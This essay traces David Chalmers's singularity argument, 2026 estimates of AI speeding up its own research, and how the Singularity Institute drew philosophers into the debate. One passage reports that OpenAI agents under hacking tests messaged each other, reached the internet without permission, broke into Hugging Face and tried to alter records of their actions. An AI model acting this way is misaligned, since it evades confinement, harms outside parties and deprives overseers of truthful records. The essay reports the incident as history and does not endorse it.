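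Even if computing is no obstacle, the equations describe something narrower than Chalmers's conclusion. Their *A* measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the number of researchers or the speed at which they work. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had suggested the name "population explosion" for the growing numbers of AI researchers in Solomonoff's model. A billion tireless copies of a good engineer would be an enormous force, but in Chalmers's terms they would still be AI, not AI++. Ord regards the models as a rough lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent. They probably would, but how much success to expect is the question the proportionality thesis addressed.

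### The loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues measure how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing. They follow one gain in efficiency around a loop. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the following is true:

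(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each factor is a ratio of percentage changes, and their product stays the same when capability is rescaled. This avoids the trouble Chalmers had with rescaled measures of intelligence. Capability appears in the loop once as an effect and once as a cause, so a rescaling that doubles the last factor halves the middle one.

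They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. The return to research is 1, as above, and the last factor is about 6.5, so the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. An extra point on the index must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since AI systems that write and run code came into use.

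The product is then about 0.6, so each gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain about six-tenths as large, and so on. The total levels off at about two and a half times the original gain. Chalmers had used a series like this to illustrate how his thesis could fail. On these estimates, the thesis was false of AI research in September 2026, at least for the machines' own contribution.

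But the margin is small. If the return to research is 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent and AI has already crossed it. Cunningham and colleagues also have ample evidence that the 9 per cent is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The signs of change come mostly from the companies. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, collected the following figures:

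- At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.
- The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.
- In 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take an expert seconds. They now do tasks that take hours or days, and a tentative extrapolation has them doing projects of several months by the middle of 2028.

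OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Estimates of the resulting speed-up vary widely. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of about four times for one of its models. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

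These figures bear mainly on Chalmers's first two premises, especially if the ability that matters is programming, as he had suggested. Models now generally beat people who are given eight to forty hours to solve a well-defined optimisation problem, and they have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. They are weaker at working out why a complicated experiment went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

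The third premise needs the loop as well as the ability, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways an acceleration could fall short. First, AI might speed up only some parts of the work. If a model's cost has two components and AI can improve only one, the total approaches the cost of the other as the first approaches zero, and the acceleration ends as a "growth spurt". This expresses Thorstad's bottleneck as an equation. Second, AI might improve rapidly at writing software and at other tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics, while its broader abilities lag. Chalmers had called this a correlation obstacle, and it now looks more important than he suggested. Ord observes that much recent progress comes from training on problems where a computer can verify the answer, and that performance may plateau where it cannot.

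### What Chalmers expected

Machine learning is the first of the routes Chalmers listed in 2010 to reach human-level AI, or come close, and it has done so as he described, by exposing a learning system to a suitable environment. In the New York talk he favored simulated evolution, and in 2012 he still wrote that artificial evolution had some strong accomplishments. Emulation, which supports the first premise in the 2012 version of his argument, has played no part.

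Chalmers was also only half right to think that software, more than hardware, stood in the way. Between 2019 and 2026, engineers improved the software enough to cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. But they also increased the computing used in training by four to five times a year from 2010 onwards, and the models' abilities rose steadily with the total. This supports the second premise, since a method that responds so reliably to more computing and better algorithms is what Chalmers meant by extendible.

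A learning system that could only imitate people might still have stalled at the human level. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to provide useful examples for machines that surpass them, and that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress after 2028. In coding and mathematics, developers have partly escaped this limit by having models make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. Of current methods, this is the closest to Chalmers's bet, although developers select among a model's answers rather than a population of creatures.

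Chalmers's safety plan has fared worse than his forecast. He wanted to withhold information about people from the first AIs, but developers trained theirs on the internet. Confinement has also failed at least once, with agents that were not superintelligent. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents a set of hacking tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

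In 2010 Chalmers said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Chan and colleagues now say that people should take seriously the possibility of AI research being fully automated within a few years, which would be more than a decade earlier than he thought likely. By 2023 Chalmers was thinking in terms of a decade, at least about the related question of conscious language models. One obstacle he saw to such models, the lack of stable goals, also matters for the explosion argument, because a machine would need such goals to design its successors on its own initiative.

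## Invited or self-started

In 2010 Chalmers could name only one philosopher, Nick Bostrom, who had already discussed the singularity. Philosophers now argue about his third premise in journal articles. One explanation is that the singularity's advocates, above all the Singularity Institute, brought philosophers into the discussion. The other is that Chalmers came to the subject by himself, and that universities and academic journals then drew in other philosophers.

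Some philosophers may have been invited to write about the singularity, and others may have started on their own. Whoever got Chalmers to write his article did not necessarily get Daniel Dennett to answer it. It is fairer to ask, for each step, who had the idea, supplied the occasion, set the questions, and paid for and published the result.

### The case for invitation

The best evidence that the invitation prompted the work comes from Chalmers himself. In the first footnote of his article, he writes that the invitation to the 2009 Summit "spurred" him to think further about ideas that had interested him since he was a student. He had published nothing on them for most of the previous twenty years. After the invitation, he had a talk ready by October and a full draft by the following spring.

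The advocates also supplied much of his material. Chalmers first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website, he referred his readers to the Institute's work on Friendly AI, and two of the six people he thanks for comments worked at the Institute. According to MIRI's list of past talks, Max More, a transhumanist with a doctorate in philosophy, asked at the 2006 Summit whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom", a question Chalmers later framed as a dispute between Hume and Kant.

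The Institute counted Chalmers's article among its successes. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued publicly that the Institute was a poor place to give money. *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, by the Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, listed some unusual things the Institute could do because it was independent of the university system. One was the Summit, which Muehlhauser said "brings in people who end up making significant contributions to the movement". His two examples were Tomer Kagan, a donor who had joined the Institute's board, and Chalmers, whose 2010 article and 2012 reply he cited by title.

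Muehlhauser was defending his organisation in front of its donors, so he had good reason to claim a famous philosopher. "The movement" is also a generous description of what Chalmers contributed to, since he had called himself an outsider at the Summit. But Muehlhauser and Chalmers agree that the Summit led to the article.

According to Karnofsky's (2011) notes on a conversation with Jasen Murray and others at the Institute, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were also working on "getting our group's ideas out to academia". The plan was to publish wherever the ideas might fit, to improve the group's prestige and its contact with other intellectuals. Murray ran a programme for visiting fellows and was not one of the Institute's leaders, but its chief operating officer, Amy Willey, also corrected the notes.

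The plan did not target philosophers in particular. Yudkowsky was going to a conference on general AI at Google that year to meet people who might help him build a team to design a Friendly AI. Philosophy journals were among the places that would publish the Institute's work, but Karnofsky told the staff that their publications were in philosophy, "which is of questionable relevance in my view", and that patents or commercial products would have impressed him more.

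The money came mostly from supporters of the cause. According to Karnofsky's notes, the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. The Summit made a small profit. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the Institute's tax filings, reports that in 2007 the Summit cost about $102,000 and three donors, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. The examiner decided to become a donor while working on the filings, but the figures come from the Institute's tax returns.

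There is no sign that any of this money paid for Chalmers's article. When the Institute did raise money for academic papers, it got much less in return. In 2010 its backers matched gifts of up to $100,000 in a "Singularity Research Challenge", and donors could choose particular proposals to support, many of them for academic papers. Most of the papers came out late or in a different form, and an outside author who took on one of them never delivered it. Two earlier papers that the Institute had funded were meant for an issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* that never appeared. The Institute gave Chalmers little more than a place on the programme, and the invitation led to an article and two double issues of a journal.

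### The case for independence

Chalmers was already interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s and defended it on television in 1996, four years before the Institute existed, so nobody there gave him the idea. In his 2012 reply, he writes that he was "pleased to get a chance" to develop these ideas at the Summit, which fits the word "spurred" in the earlier footnote. The invitation gave him a reason to do work he already thought worth doing.

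The organisers asked Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, to talk about uploading, but he chose to analyse their central argument as well. Many of them did not share his conclusions. He expected human-level AI later than most of the other speakers did, and he declined to say whether a singularity would be good or bad overall.

However, Chalmers said that advocates' books, such as Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, had probably influenced him, and that Yudkowsky's website later did too. At most, the evidence supports the view that his interest came from the wider literature, some of it by academics such as Moravec, rather than from an organisation.

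After the Summit, Chalmers gave the talk at universities and academic conferences, and the plan for a symposium came out of one of these events, in Tucson. Awret, the guest editor, says that more than twenty of the commentaries were solicited. He thanks his own university, Trinity in Washington, for its support, and Ben Goertzel for "sound advice". The programme on KurzweilAI lists Goertzel as the Institute's director of research at the time of the 2009 Summit. Awret does not say what the advice was, but it could have been about whom to invite, which would give the Institute's circle a small part in the symposium after all.

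For each stage, the people responsible were these:

| | The talk (2009) | The article (2010) | The symposium (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Chalmers, drawing on Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky | Chalmers | Chalmers and Awret |
| Occasion | The Institute's Summit | The talk and the lectures that followed it | The Tucson conference |
| Questions | Chalmers | Chalmers, with objections from New York philosophers | Chalmers's article |
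| Money | Ticket buyers, sponsors and the Institute's donors | Chalmers's university post | The journal and Awret's university |
| Publisher | The Institute, as a video | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |

The Institute has a clear role only in the first column, but the other two columns depend on it. Chalmers's lecture in Tucson was a version of his Summit talk, so without the Summit there would have been no lecture for him and Awret to discuss. He might have written about the subject later anyway, but he had already let most of two decades pass.

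### How many of the 28 authors had ties to the Institute?

If the Institute brought philosophers into the debate, some of the symposium's contributors should have had earlier ties to it. According to MIRI's lists, six of the 28 had spoken at a Summit before the symposium appeared. Bostrom spoke in 2006, Ray Kurzweil every year, and Goertzel every year from 2007 to 2010. Robin Hanson, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke in 2009, on the same programme as Chalmers. Shulman was on the Institute's staff, which brings the number of contributors with ties to seven.

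The seven include one of the nine philosophers, Bostrom, four of the eight AI researchers, and two of the remaining eleven authors, Hanson and Shulman. Bostrom published his first paper on superintelligence in 1998, before the Institute existed, so the Summits did not bring any philosopher into the symposium directly.

The authors' ties to the Institute varied with their opinions as well as their professions. Of the four who thought a singularity was likely, three had spoken at a Summit. None of the seven firm sceptics had any tie to the Institute, and of the three mild sceptics, only Hanson had one.

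A count like this leaves out looser connections, such as reading the Institute's websites or sitting in the audience. But several of the philosophers have a more obvious connection to Chalmers. Dennett had been arguing with him about consciousness for years. Richard Brown heard him give the talk in New York and blogged about it, and Jesse Prinz commented on the paper in a seminar there. Another philosopher, or a journal that had already published a great deal about Chalmers's work, invited these three into the debate.

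None of the speakers that MIRI lists for the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012 was a professor of philosophy. They included psychologists, biologists, economists, a magician and a *Jeopardy!* champion. An invitation was also not enough by itself to start a debate. Gary Drescher, whom the 2009 programme described as a philosopher and AI researcher, spoke that year about choice, causality and cooperation, but no journal built a symposium around his talk. Chalmers's standing probably made the difference, because philosophers who would have ignored a paper from the Institute could not so easily ignore one from him.

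### The Institute at philosophers' conferences

While the Institute was inviting Chalmers to its conference, its researchers were also going to philosophers' conferences. In July 2009, the month it announced the Summit, they presented two papers at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. One proposed improving AI forecasts by using probability distributions instead of stories. The other was Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions".

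In October, the month of the Summit, Shulman had two more papers at the Asia-Pacific version of the same conference, each with a co-author. One was on machine ethics and superintelligence. The other, "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence", took up a problem familiar to moral philosophers. Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best results, but they disagree about what makes results good, so a powerful machine could act very differently depending on which of them its designers followed.

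So the Institute had begun to address academic philosophers in their own terms before Chalmers spoke in New York. The effect is hard to detect. Chalmers's 2010 list of academics who had discussed the subject includes nobody from these conferences, although he later thanked Shulman for comments on his draft.

The following spring Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, took up the subject without, as far as the record shows, any prompting from Chalmers or the Institute. In *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* (Eden 2010), a call for papers dated 1 April 2010, he announced a session on the singularity at the European conference's October meeting in Munich. He also listed an affiliation with the Center for Inquiry, an American organisation that promotes science and secular thinking. The call does not mention Chalmers, whose article was still months from publication.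 It refers to Turing, Good, Vinge, John von Neumann, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the futurist Alvin Toffler.

This is the best evidence that academics would have taken up the subject without Chalmers, but it doesn't show that they would have done so without the advocates. Eden asked for papers on "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence" and on what lies beyond the "event horizon", both phrases that came from the advocates' side. The Institute was also represented at the session.

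Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, describes the talk that he and Shulman gave in Munich on 6 October. Anders Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had spoken at the 2009 Summit. He and Shulman examined what they called the hardware argument, which they attributed to Moravec and Ray Solomonoff, among others. It runs as follows:

1. Computers as powerful as the human brain will be cheap by about 2040.
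2. Within thirty years of that, they will lead to human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion.

Sandberg and Shulman argued that if there is a singularity, an early one is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. This is easiest to see if software is the main obstacle, as Chalmers also thought. If programmers find the right program early, while computers are barely fast enough to run it, the first machines will be few and slow, and people will have time to react. If they find it decades later, computers will be much cheaper, and whoever has the program can immediately run an enormous number of copies. The argument doesn't use Chalmers's premises about extendible methods or proportional gains. Sandberg and Shulman had already been thinking about the subject for years outside academic debate.

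The partnership between Sandberg and Shulman was typical. Muehlhauser thought that the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute complemented each other, because Oxford had credibility and peer-reviewed papers while the Singularity Institute could do strange things. He quoted Bostrom as saying that being inside a university made it much easier to get academics to pay attention and postdoctoral researchers to work on the subject. Oxford had recently hired Daniel Dewey, one of the Singularity Institute's research associates.

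When Chalmers lectured on the singularity in Oxford in May 2010, one of his hosts was the Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, Nick Bostrom, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. By then some people, including Bostrom, were both philosophers and advocates, which makes it harder to treat a university's involvement as proof of independence.

### *Singularity Hypotheses*

Eden's session grew into *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of twenty chapters published by the academic publisher Springer. Eden edited it with three philosophers: James Moor of Dartmouth College, Johnny Søraker of the University of Twente and Eric Steinhart of William Paterson University. Steinhart also wrote for the symposium on Chalmers's article.

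The editors sent possible authors a list of fifteen questions. Eden (2010) had put the first of them to the Munich conference in almost the same words: what exactly is the singularity hypothesis, what evidence could refute it, and what, if anything, is accelerating? The list has the questions a sceptical scientist would ask, and none is about making a superintelligent machine safe. In their call for essays, Eden, Søraker and colleagues asked for language "divorced from speculative and irrational line of argumentation".

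The call also reached the advocates through the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with the dangers of new technology, and the forum Less Wrong. Commenters on the Less Wrong post, *singularity nonfiction compilation to be written*, joked about whether non-humans could apply, one of them posing as a machine devoted to paperclips.

Institute researchers applied. According to MIRI's *Singularity Hypotheses Published* (2013), its researchers and associates wrote four of the twenty chapters. Muehlhauser co-wrote two of them, one with Salamon and one with Louie Helm. Yudkowsky wrote a third, and Joshua Fox wrote the fourth with Roman Yampolskiy, who had also contributed to the symposium. Several other authors had spoken at Summits. Leaving out the editors' overview, these are the chapters that had at least one author who had spoken at a Summit or worked with the Institute:

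| Part of the book | Chapters | With a tie to the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Machine superintelligence | 4 | 4 |
| Concerns about machine superintelligence | 5 | 5 |
| Superintelligent successors of human beings | 4 | 2 |
| Scepticism | 6 | 0 |

The pattern is even clearer than in the symposium. Counting co-authors together, everyone who argued in the first part that machine superintelligence was probable, or worried about its values in the second, came from the Institute or had appeared on its stage. None of the sceptics had either connection. The philosophers who wrote chapters, such as David Roden, Diane Proudfoot and Selmer Bringsjord, are all in the last two parts and had no tie to the Institute. Academics set the questions, chose the chapters and found the publisher, but relied on the Institute's circle for the case in favour.

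The book also had the advocates and the sceptics answer each other, whereas in the symposium Chalmers had answered both. Most chapters have a short reply by someone else. The philosopher Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky replied to a chapter in which Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued that progress might slow down. Michael Anissimov, who had co-written one of the Institute's 2009 conference papers, replied to Bringsjord.

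By this time the Institute's researchers were citing Chalmers. In a draft essay for the book, Shulman based his account of the intelligence explosion on the 2010 article, where an earlier writer would have cited Good or Yudkowsky. He also adopted Chalmers's term "motivational defeaters" for the possibility that people would choose to restrict or slow AI research. He countered that a lead in AI might bring a military advantage, which could push states into an arms race. He had been working on arms races since at least 2009, so Chalmers gave him a vocabulary for an idea he already had. The draft is not among the chapters of the finished book.

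Supporters saw the advantage of Chalmers's 2010 article at once. One wrote in a summary of it that singularitarian authors would be pleased that they could cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind. Chalmers had taken the idea from advocates' websites and books, and his article gave them a version they could use in academic journals.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

Huw Price's case is closer to pure invitation. It began with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas, had found nobody, and had become a donor. Tallinn spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits.

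Price, an Australian philosopher known for his work on time and causation, was about to take up a chair at Cambridge when he shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from cancer or heart disease. In 2012 they and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies dangers that could wipe out humanity.

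In this case an advocate raised the concern and provided the occasion to act on it, while the philosopher provided a university setting. Chalmers had needed much less persuading. In both cases a supporter of the Institute approached an established philosopher, who then built something academic out of the conversation. The Institute did not control the result in either case.

### How others have told the story

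The people closest to these events mostly say the idea of the singularity moved into universities from outside. In the abstract of his commentary, Hutter, a Summit speaker who had commented on Chalmers's draft, writes that the idea began in science fiction, later reached popular science magazines, and took decades to interest "serious philosophers". He credits Chalmers with the first thorough analysis of it in a respected philosophy journal. Awret, who edited the symposium, says much the same. Their account makes the symposium look like the idea's arrival in universities. This is broadly right, but it leaves out people such as Hofstadter and John Leslie, who had been discussing machine successors from inside universities since the 1990s.

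Eden and Moor's book gives a very different history, in which philosophers had the idea first. Its overview, which Eden and colleagues wrote with the transhumanist David Pearce, starts in 1807 with Hegel, who described human culture climbing towards a final state of absolute knowledge. It continues with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought the universe was evolving, at an accelerating rate, towards pure mind. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of technology, measured by how much coal society burned, and his later calculations put the turning point at about 2025. The French priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a worldwide communication network and a coming "critical point" in human evolution.

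These precedents are real, but their resemblance to Chalmers's ideas doesn't show that they influenced him. He traces his interest to Moravec and Yudkowsky, not to Hegel or Peirce. Most of the precedents also concern a different idea. The overview treats acceleration and a sudden break as the marks of a singularity, while Chalmers's argument requires only machines that can design better machines, not a long-run trend. In Yudkowsky's terms, the overview is mainly a history of the accelerating-change school.

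One precedent does have a traceable link to the intelligence explosion. In *Erewhon*, a novel from the 1870s, the English writer Samuel Butler imagined a people who had banned advanced machines for fear that machines would evolve beyond them. Turing referred to the novel in 1951 when he predicted that machines would one day take control. So a mathematician had taken up the worry about machine successors decades before the Institute existed.

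Steinhart, one of the book's editors, came to the subject through Teilhard, about whom he had published in 2008, a year before Chalmers's talk. Chalmers's footnote of exceptions does not include him. Steinhart is a better example than Chalmers of a philosopher who came to the subject independently, in his case through theology, although Teilhard interests transhumanists too.

Some critics see the whole subject as the work of a single transhumanist movement, and the personal connections give them some evidence. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. By 2010 the association had changed its name to Humanity+, Goertzel chaired its board, and Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute who brought Chalmers to New York, was a member. These four men account for one symposium article and half of another, a large part of the book's overview, two of its chapters,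 and the invitation to Chalmers.

Membership in a common movement does not explain why the other authors took part. Dennett, Prinz and Bringsjord were not transhumanists, and neither were most of the symposium's sceptics. Chalmers is harder to place because he shared the transhumanist hope of being uploaded or reconstructed, but he used a theory of consciousness that most transhumanists rejected to argue that this was possible.

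Other critics regard the singularity as a religious idea. The overview quotes the joke that it is the "rapture of the nerds", a reference to the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Bringsjord and his co-authors called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning based on faith, not evidence. Proudfoot asked in the title of her chapter whether software immortality was science or faith. She had criticised Kurzweil's philosophy in *Science* in 1999, so she had been writing about the singularity's advocates for thirteen years without an invitation from any of them.
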